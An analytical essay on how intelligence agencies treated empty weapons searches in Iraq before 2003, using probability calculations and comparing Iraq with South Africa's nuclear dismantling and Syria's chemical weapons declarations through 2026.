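Before UNMOVIC's inspectors reached Iraq in November 2002, American officials already had an explanation for why a search might find nothing even if Iraq had weapons: Iraq was skilled at hiding them. Iraq had deceived inspectors for years, which made the explanation believable. But it could explain away any failure to find weapons, so it left open how much an empty search should count as evidence that Iraq had none.

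### Seeing "only a portion"

On 1 October 2002 the US intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq, a joint assessment for senior officials. According to the released *Key Judgments* (2002), the analysts thought they were "seeing only a portion" of Iraq's efforts on weapons of mass destruction because of its "vigorous denial and deception". They acknowledged that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programmes. Even so, they had high confidence both that they were failing to detect parts of the programmes and that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

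The analysts had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile but thought it was probably at least 100 tonnes and possibly as much as 500. They inferred from gaps in Iraq's accounts that it had a hidden force of up to a few dozen Scud missiles.

The State Department's intelligence bureau was more cautious about the nuclear programme. It believed that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons and might be making a serious effort to get them, but it considered the evidence inadequate to show such an effort. It also declined to predict when Iraq could have a bomb.

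The CIA published a shorter version three days later, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, a chapter of the US Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report, compares the two texts and describes their key judgments as almost identical. But the public version turned the analysts' judgment that they were seeing only a portion of Iraq's efforts into a statement of fact, "Baghdad hides large portions of Iraq's WMD efforts", which the British Iraq Inquiry later quoted.

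When Powell presented the American case to the Security Council on 5 February 2003, he cited an intercepted conversation in which one Republican Guard commander ordered another to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they came up. Powell took the order as proof that Iraq was obstructing the inspectors. A later Pentagon study concluded that he and the intelligence agencies had misread it, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*. The study described the order as an Iraqi attempt to cooperate that backfired because of Saddam's record.

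Commanders with nerve agents to hide might well give such an order, but so might commanders who feared that old paperwork would look bad to inspectors. Much of what the intercept seemed to prove came from what listeners already believed about Iraq. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, the political scientist Jervis (2010) observed that people would have drawn very different conclusions from the same reports if they had come from Canada.

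Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld defended this way of thinking by saying, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Jervis saw some truth in this, since Western governments had for years failed to notice that the Soviet Union was still making biological weapons after signing a treaty banning them, and had also missed a chemical weapons programme in Albania. But he argued that if missing evidence never counted, we would have to assume that every country was pursuing such weapons until it proved otherwise, and it is unclear what could prove that it was not.

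### How much an empty search should change a belief

Probability theory gives a precise answer. Let *p* be how likely someone thinks it is, before a search, that the weapons exist. Let *d* be the detection probability, the chance that the search would find them if they did. A search can come up empty in two ways. Either the weapons exist and the searchers miss them, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*), or there are no weapons, which has probability 1 − *p*. The belief after an empty search is the first probability as a share of the two together:

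*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*]

Suppose that an official is 90 per cent sure that Iraq has weapons, and that a search has an even chance of finding them. If the search finds nothing, the official should still be about 82 per cent sure, because 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) is 0.82. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody measured the detection probability in Iraq.

| Detection probability | Belief after one empty search, starting from 0.9 | Independent empty searches needed to bring belief down to 1 per cent |
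|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 3 |

Rumsfeld's line that "the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is strictly true only if the search had no chance of finding anything. It is nearly true of a single poor search, which lowers the official's belief that the weapons exist by only one percentage point. But many poor searches that all find nothing can together be strong evidence that the weapons don't exist.

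People who reason correctly from the same search can still disagree if they started from different beliefs. Suppose a search finds nothing, but had an even chance of finding the weapons if they existed. The official who was 90 per cent sure the weapons existed is now 82 per cent sure, and a colleague who was 50 per cent sure is now 33 per cent sure. The search halved the odds for both, from 9:1 to 4.5:1 for the official and from 1:1 to 1:2 for the colleague.

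The table assumes that the searches are independent, so that each has a fresh chance of finding what the earlier ones missed, but the inspections in Iraq were not independent. Conetta argued in *Disarming Iraq* (2003) that more than 2,000 inspections since 1991 that found no hidden stores should have increased confidence that Iraq had not hidden large amounts. They should have, but by less than 2,000 independent searches would have. Many teams returned to sites that inspectors already knew, and all of those visits would have missed a weapon kept somewhere else.

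Some hiding places may defeat every search of a given kind, as UNMOVIC feared mobile laboratories would. Suppose that, if Iraq has weapons, there is a one-in-five chance that it has hidden them in a way that no inspection can detect. Each search has an even chance of finding the weapons if Iraq has hidden them less well. The official's belief then divides three ways:

| Empty searches so far | Weapons that no search can find | Weapons that a search could find | No weapons |
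|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 72% | 10% |
| 1 | 28% | 56% | 16% |
| 2 | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| 5 | 60% | 7% | 33% |
| 10 | 64% | Less than 1% | 36% |

The official's belief that Iraq has weapons never falls below 64 per cent, however many searches find nothing. By the tenth search, almost all of that belief is in weapons that inspectors could not find, so more searches of the same kind would barely lower it. Only other evidence could lower it much further, such as testimony from people who would have hidden the weapons. The Iraq Survey Group obtained much more of this evidence than UNMOVIC could.

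The 64 per cent limit comes from the assumption about hiding methods. If the official thinks half of the methods would defeat every search, belief never falls below 82 per cent. An official who assumes that the other side is very good at hiding things has therefore largely decided in advance how much the inspectors can achieve.

The calculation also treats all the weapons alike, but inspectors were far more likely to find an enrichment plant than a vial of bacteria. An empty search should therefore have reduced the fear of a large, working programme much more than the fear of a few leftovers. Conetta argued similarly in April 2003 that any capability Iraq had kept was not "especially large, ready, or reliable".

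### Treating both results as signs of guilt

Jervis quotes a CIA memo saying that the agency had stepped up its efforts to locate Iraq's suspected biological production units, "but years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden". The second table shows that this is partly right, because the probability of weapons that no search can find rises with every empty search, from 18 per cent to 64. But the memo left out the possibility that there were no weapons, which also becomes more probable, rising from 10 per cent to 36.

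It is a worse mistake to think that an empty search leaves the overall belief unchanged or makes it stronger. A find would take the official from 90 per cent to certainty. Before the search, with an even chance of success, there is a 45 per cent chance of a find and a 55 per cent chance of an empty search. The official's present belief has to equal the average of the two later beliefs, weighted by those chances:

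0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.82 = 0.90

If finding weapons would make an official more confident that Iraq had them, finding none has to make that official less confident. An official who would be just as sure after an empty search must think the inspectors had no chance of finding anything.

Governments interpreted Iraq's conduct in the same way. For nearly four years, its refusal to admit inspectors looked like a sign that it had something to hide. When Saddam let them back in the autumn of 2002, the American agencies judged that he had done so partly because he was confident he could hide his programmes. Either explanation was possible, but if refusing and admitting inspectors both pointed to weapons, Iraq's decision was no evidence of whether it had any.

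Iraq's long record of deception gave the agencies good reason to expect searches to miss things, and so to lower the detection probability. If it falls from 0.5 to 0.1, an empty search leaves the official's belief at 89 per cent instead of 82. But evidence that Iraq was good at hiding weapons could at most cancel the effect of the search. To raise the belief above 90 per cent, the official would need evidence that was more likely if Iraq had weapons than if it had none, such as catching Iraqi officers moving filled shells. Even obstruction was weaker evidence than it looked, because Saddam's fears for his own safety could also explain it.

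### What the inquiries found

President Bush's commission on intelligence concluded in *Case Study* that analysts had shifted the burden of proof, "requiring evidence that Iraq did *not* have WMD". It found that they had begun with a reasonable suspicion but came to presume it was correct, and then took contrary information as a sign that Iraq was still concealing its programmes.

The Security Council had also put the burden of proof on Iraq, but it did so because it had to decide whether to lift sanctions and needed a rule for questions that nobody could settle. The analysts had to estimate how likely it was that Iraq had weapons. Missing evidence should make that estimate less certain in both directions. By applying the Council's rule, the analysts treated missing evidence as a reason to believe the weapons existed.

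The commission's main example was the aluminium tubes. They had the same dimensions and material as tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts who believed the tubes were for centrifuges called the rocket explanation a "cover story". The commission described the result as a theory that "almost could not be disproved", because analysts took evidence both for and against it as support.

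Time could also count against Iraq. In October 1997 the agencies' nuclear experts estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb. They had no firm evidence that it had started, but because six years had passed since the 1991 war, they could not be sure that it hadn't. While that remained uncertain, each year without evidence of a programme brought the worst case closer. Each such year could also have counted as evidence against a large programme, which would probably have shown some sign of itself.

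The CIA reviewed its own reasoning in "Misreading Intentions", a secret paper dated 5 January 2006. The National Security Archive obtained a censored copy and described it in *A Classified CIA Mea Culpa on Iraq* (2012). The reviewers found that analysts had spent too little time considering whether Iraq had changed. They judged that by the end of 1995 Iraq's statements were "for the most part, accurate". Analysts had noticed Iraq's deceptions but misread the reasons for them, because they thought about weapons rather than what a "paranoid dictatorship" would want to protect.

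Real cooperation could increase suspicion of Iraq. In passages published by Time magazine, the reviewers wrote that "clumsy but genuine Iraqi moves toward transparency" had "seemed to confirm" that Iraq could and would hide evidence. The papers from the chicken farm, for example, proved that Iraq had lied in the past, but they were also a sign of new openness. Outsiders could only guess whether that openness would last.

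The reviewers wrote after the Iraq Survey Group had reported, so they knew which of Iraq's claims to believe. Analysts in 1996 did not have that knowledge, and Iraq was still giving them false details about its anthrax. They were right to distrust those details, but they went too far in concluding that the main claim was also false.

The Senate committee asked the agencies for their negative evidence, meaning reports from people who might have known about weapons programmes and had seen nothing. Jervis writes that this was hard to supply because the agencies had no simple way to retrieve it. He thinks that CIA officers rarely asked sources what they had *not* seen, and that headquarters would probably not have passed such reports on to the analysts. Many empty results therefore never reached the analysts, who mostly saw positive reports.

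In early 2002 the CIA told its officers around the world to look for information about Iraq's weapons. An officer who asks for signs of weapons is likely to receive reports of them, whether or not the weapons exist. Jervis contrasts this instruction with how British intelligence asked about a suspected German weapon during the Second World War. It worded its questions neutrally so that agents would not know what answer it expected.

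Analysts could also have asked what other evidence a programme would have left. Jervis notes that they had no sign that Iraq was seeking the other parts of a centrifuge, or taking the safety precautions that mobile germ factories would have needed. When satellite photographs appeared to contradict one of Curveball's main claims, analysts dismissed the images as Iraqi deception.

### When the inspectors found nothing

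Neither the British nor the American intelligence agencies reassessed their conclusions when they received new results from UNMOVIC. According to Jervis, Lord Butler's 2004 review of British weapons intelligence called the lack of interest in what the inspectors had failed to find "odd". Analysts may have thought that UNMOVIC was visiting the wrong places, because it had time to follow up only half of the leads Britain had supplied and the United States may not have shared everything it knew.

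That is a fair reason to assign the search a lower detection probability, but governments had passed on these leads because they thought they were good places to look. If the first half of such a list leads to no weapons, there is less reason to trust the second half, particularly if both came from the same sources. UNMOVIC also found nothing at a site that was supposed to be a key biological weapons facility, and it saw Iraq using the aluminium tubes in rockets. These findings should have weakened the American case more than the same number of visits to places nobody had reported would have.

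Jervis suspects people in the agencies stopped looking hard at the evidence once they understood that Washington and London were committed to overthrowing Saddam. When an officer questioned the use of Curveball's claims in Powell's speech, his superior replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curveball said or didn't say". This is only one exchange, and Jervis thinks offices stopped looking hard at different times.

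There is a separate dispute over whether political pressure shaped the October 2002 estimate. *Intelligence Failures* (2004), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, noted that the estimate was more alarming than earlier ones. It said that Cheney's repeated visits to the CIA, the haste of the work and the unusually large number of dissents suggested undue influence but did not prove it. The Bush commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments.

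Jervis largely agrees with the commission. He points out that foreign intelligence services, including those of countries that opposed the war, shared the belief that Iraq had active programmes. American analysts also resisted pressure to say Saddam was working with al-Qaeda. But this comparison covers only how the belief arose. Pressure could still have kept it in place in early 2003, when the inspectors' results gave the analysts a reason to reconsider.

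Carnegie also offered an explanation that did not depend on pressure. It thought the agencies had overestimated Iraq's chemical and biological weapons even before 2002, possibly because they assumed that anything without "absolute proof of destruction" still existed. Iraq had destroyed most of its proof in 1991, so that assumption would have kept the estimates high no matter how little anyone found.

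### Reasonable but too certain

Jervis accepts most of these criticisms but denies that better work would have produced the right answer. He thinks the most reasonable assessment would have been that Iraq probably had active programmes and a small stockpile. He says the evidence was good enough for a civil suit, where the more likely account wins, but not for a criminal conviction.

The strength of the starting belief is central to Jervis's argument. Saddam had used chemical weapons, had hidden his programmes from inspectors, and had money, scientists and a motive. The true explanations for Iraq's conduct would have sounded far-fetched before the war. Jervis asks who would have believed that Iraqi scientists could not account for anthrax because they had dumped it near a palace and feared Saddam's anger. He defends relying on what is plausible as sensible, since scientists often get results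 that contradict well-established laws and usually throw out the data.

He complains that the analysts did not realise how much of their conclusion rested on plausibility. They believed a weak report because it fitted what they already thought, then counted it as further evidence for it. They also overestimated how many separate sources they had. Several weak reports can make a strong case only if they are independent, and the same is true of repeated searches. Curveball's stories about biological weapons led chemical weapons analysts to raise their own estimates, although he had told them nothing about chemical weapons.

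The Bush commission went further than Jervis. It thought that the agencies "could and should have come much closer" to the truth, and faulted them for not telling policymakers how little evidence they had. One of the officials responsible for the estimate, quoted by the website ProCon, still believed that they had been "on solid ground". The three positions partly concern different questions, since an analyst could reasonably have thought in October 2002 that Iraq probably had weapons and still have been wrong to call this a high-confidence judgment.

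Jervis's defence is stronger for October 2002 than for March 2003. He wrote that a responsible judgment "could not have been that the programs had ceased", and the inspectors had not ruled out hidden biological agents by the time they left. But they had a good chance of detecting a revived nuclear programme, and they had found no sign of one. Jervis's point about negative evidence implies that the estimated likelihood of a nuclear programme should have fallen a long way by March, even if the estimated likelihood of hidden anthrax had barely changed.

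He also considers whether the failure owed much to chance. Without Curveball, he thinks, the agencies would almost certainly have said they knew little about the scale of any biological programme. A single CIA analyst with a background in uranium enrichment quickly concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges, and his superiors passed this on to policymakers before other agencies had examined the evidence. With someone else in his job, the nuclear estimate would probably have been close to the State Department's. The general suspicion would have remained, but without much of the apparent proof.

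### Whether any proof would have been enough

Governments that agree on how likely the weapons are can still disagree about what to do, because they may expect different losses from a war or from leaving weapons in Saddam's hands. A government that compares the two would expect to lose less by going to war whenever the probability of weapons is greater than the loss from war divided by the loss from leaving the weapons. If leaving them would be twice as bad as war, the threshold is 50 per cent. If it would be a hundred times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent.

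At the lower threshold, the official in the example would choose peace only after ten independent searches had found nothing, each with an even chance of finding weapons if they existed. If a fifth of hiding methods defeat every search, no number of searches would be enough, because the official's belief that weapons existed would never fall below 64 per cent. At that level, war looks like the better choice whenever the loss is more than about one and a half times the cost of war.

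Debs and Monteiro, two political scientists at Yale, explain the war in much this way. In their theory, a state decides whether to start developing a nuclear weapon, which will take time. If its opponent could see everything, the state would never start, because the opponent could credibly threaten to attack before the weapon was ready. Detection is imperfect, so the state may be tempted to build in secret, and the opponent may attack on suspicion. War becomes more likely as information gets worse, and as the expected shift in power grows compared with what the opponent would lose by attacking.

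One explanation for the war is that the attacks of 11 September 2001 made the United States much more worried about unlikely disasters. It links this worry to the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Cheney, under which the government should treat a small chance of a catastrophe as a certainty. Washington therefore demanded "incontrovertible evidence" that Iraq had disarmed, and went to war when it could not get it. North Korea did have a nuclear programme, but attacking it would have been far more dangerous because it could have inflicted enormous damage in a conventional war. This explanation treats the decision to invade Iraq as rational but does not endorse it.

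This account fits the change in American policy after September 2001 well, but it fits the spring of 2003 less well. Debs and Monteiro treat an Iraqi nuclear weapon as the main American fear and say that the inspections produced ambiguous results. But the ambiguity was mostly about chemical and biological weapons. The IAEA expected to give the Council its assurance on the nuclear question within months. If uncertainty about nuclear weapons was the main reason for the decision, waiting would have been a relatively easy way to reduce it, though keeping an army ready near Iraq was expensive.

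They could reply that the real problem was that Saddam could not credibly promise never to build a weapon, whatever he had in 2003. Bush made a similar argument after the war, saying that he would have invaded even if he had known the truth about the weapons, because sanctions and inspections could at best have slowed Saddam down. But on this reasoning, proof that Iraq had disarmed would not have prevented the war, since it would have shown only what Iraq had at that moment.

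Other scholars think the weapons were never the main reason for the invasion. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides the literature into two schools. The security school, which includes Jervis, Debs and the historian Melvyn Leffler, holds that the Bush administration wanted above all to protect the country after the September 11 attacks. The hegemony school, which includes Ahsan Butt, holds that it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance and used the weapons as a pretext. Stieb does not take sides, but notes that both schools work from the same small body of documents. The security school mostly accepts what officials said about their motives, while the hegemony school thinks officials had good reason to hide some of them.

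The two schools also disagree about whether the diplomacy of late 2002 and early 2003 was a real attempt to avoid war or a way of making a decision already taken look legitimate. Several dates suggest that the decision came early. Jervis, although he belongs to the security school, thinks Bush was moving towards war in the winter of 2001–2 and that new information would not have stopped him after that. Neither the administration nor the intelligence agencies thought the October estimate was necessary, and the agencies wrote it in a rush because Congress insisted. It is therefore unlikely to have persuaded the administration to go to war.

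The timing is harder to reconcile with the claim that the war was only about dominance. Bush entered office promising restraint, and according to the security school he made no serious move against Saddam in his first nine months. The ambitions that the hegemony school describes already existed then, so they do not by themselves explain why he acted when he did. Its scholars can answer that the September 11 attacks gave him the opportunity. Jervis also points out that American commanders protected their troops against chemical attack, and that officials were astonished when searches found no weapons. They apparently believed that the weapons existed, but they could still have used the danger as a pretext for a war they wanted anyway.

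When Bush decided on war matters more to the question of proof than why he did. A president who had decided by early 2002 for the sake of national security would have been as hard to satisfy a year later as one who wanted to dominate the region. But Bush's state of mind is difficult to establish, and Jervis doubts that Bush himself knows what he would have done with different information.

Bush also needed other people's support. Jervis argues that Powell, many Democrats and many members of Britain's Labour Party overcame their reluctance only because they believed that Saddam's weapons capability was growing. He doubts that they would have backed the war with better information. Reasonable doubt about the weapons might have been enough to dissuade them. But Congress authorised the use of force in October 2002, before the inspectors had returned and could raise such doubt. The House of Commons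 voted on 18 March 2003, after more than three months of inspections, but the British agencies had still not reassessed their conclusions.

France, Germany and Russia wanted the inspections to continue. If Jervis is right that their intelligence services also believed Iraq had the weapons, these governments differed from Washington mainly about the danger and the choices available. Conetta made the case for inspections as a third choice besides war and trusting Saddam. Inspections made it harder for Iraq to rebuild its programmes, prevented it from testing weapons or training with them, and would have given early warning if it tried to break out of these limits. With inspectors in the country, a hidden stock would have been less dangerous, so governments could have accepted more doubt about whether it existed.

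This policy depended on the inspectors being able to stay, and nobody knew how long Iraq would have cooperated once the armies had gone home. But Iraq could have met the policy's standard, because Resolution 1284 tied the suspension of the trade bans to cooperation and did not require proof that nothing was hidden.

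## South Africa and Syria: the same question with other outcomes

South Africa built six nuclear bombs, took them apart in secret and destroyed most of its papers about them, but other governments still believed it when it said that none remained. Syria declared its chemical weapons in 2013 and gave them up for destruction under international supervision, but inspectors never accepted that it had declared everything, and in 2026 they found bombs and rockets that it had left out. Comparing Iraq with these two countries helps to separate the difficulties Iraq made for itself from those any government would face in proving that it has no weapons left.

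### South Africa's secret dismantling

South Africa began secret research on nuclear explosives in 1971, at first for possible use in mining, and turned it into a weapons programme in 1974. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), South Africa had six complete devices and the uranium core of a seventh when it stopped production in November 1989. President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled on 26 February 1990. Armscor, the state arms company, melted down the highly enriched uranium and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation, which had produced it. The last of it arrived on 6 September 1991, ten days before South Africa's inspection agreement with the IAEA came into force.

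The inspectors never saw a bomb. South Africa had not belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty while it was building its bombs, so it had broken no agreement. It also had no duty to explain where its enriched uranium came from, according to *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023), by an American weapons engineer who inspected both South Africa and Iraq for the IAEA. Outside observers guessed the uranium's origin correctly, but the government said nothing for eighteen months. At first it hoped never to admit the programme had existed, according to South African History Online.

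On 17 March 1993 de Klerk ordered the destruction of the programme's documents. Officials finished on 23 March, and de Klerk told parliament about the bombs the next day. By one estimate they had destroyed 12,000 documents, apparently to stop any later government from rebuilding the weapons.

Up to this point the story closely resembles Iraq's, but South Africa had kept the uranium from its bombs and the records of the plant that enriched it.

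### Checking the uranium

On 30 October 1991 South Africa gave the IAEA an inventory of all its nuclear material. Inspectors began checking it in November, and by September 1993 they had made 22 trips and more than 150 inspections. A separate team of senior staff looked for anything the inventory left out. In September 1992 it reported no evidence that the list of sites or material was incomplete. However, it could not reconcile the figures for uranium-235, the form of uranium a bomb needs, at either of the country's two enrichment plants.

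Enrichment sorts uranium atoms without creating or destroying any, so the uranium-235 that enters a plant should equal the total that leaves it. A shortfall could mean hidden bomb material, but a small measuring error could also produce one. In an invented example, a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, containing about 700 kilograms of uranium-235. Its owner declares 300 kilograms of product enriched to 90 per cent, which contains 270 kilograms of uranium-235. The remaining 99.7 tonnes should contain 430 kilograms, or 0.43 per cent. If the figure in old laboratory records is 0.41 per cent, about 21 kilograms seem to be missing, close to the 25 kilograms that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

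The team concentrated on the pilot plant, which had made the bomb material. During four more visits, it went through records of particular periods of operation and shutdown with the corporation's staff. Technical reports described how chemical losses peculiar to the plant's process gas and construction materials had affected its output. These explanations substantially reduced the discrepancy. The IAEA did not publish a figure for the remainder, but said it was "reasonable to conclude", given the normal uncertainties in such old data, that the uranium-235 balance was consistent with the uranium fed into the plant.

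The team also used many thousands of the plant's operating records, which covered even its shutdowns, to calculate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made. The result agreed with South Africa's declaration. UNSCOM had attempted a similar calculation for Iraq's anthrax with far fewer records. South Africa could have forged some of its records, but the IAEA took samples of the originals, and a forger would have had to make thousands of pages agree with one another and with the uranium in storage.

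The team gave lower priority to the other plant, whose product was only slightly enriched. Heinonen (2014), in *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, notes that work on the completeness of that plant's figures continued after the 1993 report.

### Checking the bombs

Between April and August 1993 the team returned with weapons experts to examine the dismantled programme. Kelley, who did the weapons work, estimates that it took about 30 person-days in the field. The team audited the transfers of highly enriched uranium between the Atomic Energy Corporation and Armscor and concluded that all of it had come back. It found that the numbers on surviving bomb parts matched Armscor's logbooks of how each device was built. It also interviewed the main people who had worked in the programme.

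South Africa had kept no record of dismantling its experimental models or its first device, which it had meant for a demonstration test. It also had not recorded how much natural and depleted uranium the programme had used, because, officials said, they had regarded it as ordinary metal of little value. UNSCOM had not accepted a similar excuse from Iraq for its missing destruction records. The IAEA accepted South Africa's and reported "no indication" that substantial amounts of this uranium were unaccounted for. It probably accepted the excuse in part because such uranium cannot fuel a bomb of the kind South Africa had built, so any missing uranium could not have been used to make a hidden one.

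The team got into every place it asked to see, including some that South Africa had not listed. But by agreement, South Africa barred questions about the programme's foreign suppliers, because the answers might have led to prosecutions for breaking sanctions, and about the aircraft or missiles meant to carry the bombs. Kelley writes that the inspectors considered these limits reasonable and that the limits did not hinder their work. Iraq also protected its suppliers, but inspectors there needed the names to check Iraq's totals, because it had far fewer other records to offer.

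Inspectors in South Africa also had a rule for when to stop, and it was more practical than any test the Security Council gave UNSCOM for Iraq. They treated a bomb part as destroyed once nobody could measure its critical dimensions or recognise its purpose, and restoring it would be neither faster nor cheaper than designing a new one. They applied a similar test to two shafts South Africa dug in the Kalahari desert for underground explosions. In July 1993 crews filled the shafts with sand and plugs of reinforced concrete, until reopening them would be harder or more expensive than digging new ones.

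The IAEA itself added to the loss of evidence. It advised South Africa to destroy the remaining sensitive parts and drawings, and to destroy the archive after keeping it for three months in case of further questions. This made sense to keep bomb designs from spreading, but it left later investigators less to check. According to Kelley, the agency then lost its own files on the day-to-day inspections in the late 1990s and shredded some of them when they turned up in 2008. He concludes that nobody should destroy evidence before it can be thoroughly analyzed.

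### Why other governments accepted the result

The IAEA's conclusion about South Africa was no more strongly worded than its statements about Iraq. It found "no indication to suggest" that any sensitive bomb parts remained in usable form, and it had no information suggesting undeclared sites. The IAEA's member states took note of the report that autumn and asked the country to continue its policy of full transparency.

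Some people doubted de Klerk. The African National Congress (ANC), which would soon negotiate an end to his party's rule, demanded the official report on the dismantling. Green Left's *ANC demands full truth on nuclear weapons* also cited an estimate by Gary Milhollin, an American nuclear weapons expert, that six bombs would have needed 150 kilograms of enriched uranium. That left 250 kilograms of South Africa's supposed stock. As with the anthrax, this difference did not show that anything was hidden. South Africa had already declared a large stock to the IAEA, and it later kept hundreds of kilograms for civilian use under inspection. The ANC had strong reason to expose a hidden bomb after it came to power in 1994, but no such disclosure followed.

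Verification still took years. Kelley dates the official check of the inventory to 1995, and the IAEA did not formally conclude that all nuclear material in South Africa was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for until 2010. Inspectors were still working out the contents of some waste in 2012. Other governments had long since stopped worrying, because they saw that the country wanted to end its international isolation and had no obvious use for a secret bomb. Nobody was threatening to attack it if inspectors found a discrepancy, so the IAEA could take its time.

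### The American comparison of January 2003

Ten years after de Klerk's speech, the US government used South Africa to argue that Iraq had not disarmed. The White House's *What Does Disarmament Look Like?* (2003), published on 23 January, named South Africa, Ukraine and Kazakhstan as models. It listed three signs of real disarmament: a decision at the highest political level, national efforts to dismantle the weapons, and full, open cooperation with inspectors. The next day, the White House's *Global Message* (2003) reported "few if any signs" that Iraq had made such a decision. On 27 January, Blix also contrasted Iraq with South Africa in the Security Council.

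Other officials made the same argument. Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz stressed that South Africa had provided "complete access" and thousands of documents (Rhem, *Wolfowitz*, 2003). National security adviser Condoleezza Rice wrote in an essay that Iraq's behaviour "could not offer a starker contrast" (quoted in VOA, *Iraq Is Lying*, 2003).

Much of this was a fair description of conduct. South Africa opened its weapons programme without any legal duty to do so, while Iraq evaded its duty for years. South African staff helped the inspectors explain discrepancies. In January 2003 Iraqi scientists were still refusing to talk without an observer present.

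However, the officials made South Africa look more open than it had been. It had dismantled its bombs in secret, did not tell IAEA inspectors about them while they were working in the country, and destroyed its weapons papers just before it disclosed the bombs. From 1991 to early 1993 it would have failed the third test.

The comparison also assumed that Iraq still had weapons to give up, which is what it was meant to show. Ukraine and Kazakhstan had inherited Soviet nuclear weapons, so outsiders could watch the weapons being removed. South Africa could still show inspectors the uranium from its bombs. Iraq had no stockpile left to hand over, so it could offer only documents and witnesses, and it had too few of both. Its failure to behave like South Africa was good evidence of past bad faith but much weaker evidence of hidden weapons.

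The closest comparison is between the two countries' nuclear programmes, where Iraq had come much nearer to the South African standard by March 2003. Kelley writes that Iraq "completely reversed course" that year and cooperated extensively with the IAEA, which had by then surveyed the ruins of its old programme for more than a decade. He thinks the agency thoroughly documented the absence of a nuclear programme, which is more than the agency claimed at the time. One lesson he draws is that other governments may not accept a successful disarmament.

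### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, on 14 September 2013. A few weeks earlier, a sarin attack had killed roughly 1,400 people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus, and President Bashar al-Assad's government wanted to avoid air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which monitors compliance with the treaty, coordinated their removal and destruction.

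The OPCW then spent years asking what Syria had left out of its declaration. In 2023 it said it still could not consider the declaration accurate and complete. By September 2026 it had raised 26 issues and resolved seven, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. The other 19 might involve substantial quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. Syria had listed 26 locations with chemical weapons, and the OPCW had reason to believe there were about 100 more, according to the Associated Press's *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

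A list of open issues could not by itself show whether Syria was hiding weapons, because UNMOVIC's list for Iraq was longer and Iraq had no stockpile. But people in Syria were still dying in chemical attacks. OPCW investigators established that Assad's forces had used sarin and chlorine, which his government denied. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical, so its use proved little about a hidden stock. Sarin has no ordinary civilian use, so when aircraft dropped it on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, three years after Syria had supposedly given up its weapons, the attack showed that Syria had either kept some sarin or could still make more.

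Invented numbers can show how much evidence of use matters. Suppose someone begins with even odds that Syria kept some chemical weapons, and thinks gaps in its declaration are one and a half times as likely if it did. The gaps raise the probability from 50 to only 60 per cent, because a government at war may lose track of its weapons without hiding any. Suppose a sarin attack by Syrian forces is also twenty times as likely if the government kept some weapons. After such an attack, the odds rise to 30 to 1, or about 97 per cent. Iraq's accusers could point to gaps and a bad record, but not to any use of chemical weapons after 1991.

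In 2021 the treaty's members suspended some of Syria's rights in the OPCW. They could not force Syria to open the undeclared sites, so the main question stayed unsettled until rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024.

### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Syria's new government invited the inspectors in, and the OPCW has had a continuous presence there since November 2025. By March 2026 it had begun a complete inventory of sites, equipment and munitions, using laboratory samples and interviews with people who had worked in the programme (OPCW, 2026).

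In early May 2026 inspectors began visiting the undeclared locations they considered most important, and within weeks they had found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets at several of them. The bombs matched those used at Khan Shaykhun and at Ltamenah, another town attacked in 2017, and the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. Syria's envoy to the OPCW counted more than 70 bombs and rockets, along with ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing and storing it. The OPCW itself confirmed the undeclared munitions, but the more detailed count is Syria's. The reports connect the finds to Assad's own programme, not to the Iraqi weapons that some people believed had gone to Syria before the 2003 invasion.

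The speed of the discovery suggests that the leads were good. Inspectors in Syria went to places they had long wanted to see and soon found weapons. UNMOVIC followed up half of the sites on Britain's list and found no weapons. Syria also had witnesses who no longer feared the old government, while Iraq had them only after Saddam had gone.

UN News' *Syria* quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, calling the finds a "momentous discovery". Britain took them as more proof that Assad had tried to deceive the world, and France warned that they were "only just beginning to reveal the extent" of what he had hidden. Russia questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame. The new Syrian government stood to gain from exposing its predecessor, since it wanted its rights in the OPCW back and recovered them in July. But Damascus is unlikely to have invented the finds, because the inspectors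 examined the weapons themselves and the designs matched remains from earlier attacks.

In June Syria corrected Assad's declaration, adding a production plant, two storage sites and the hidden munitions, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, all of them empty. This was the first time since 2014 that it had verified the destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria. In early November OPCW inspectors identified what they believed was more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to the Syrian state news agency's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026). On 26 November the news agency announced that a first chemical missile had been destroyed under OPCW verification, according to *La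 Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026).

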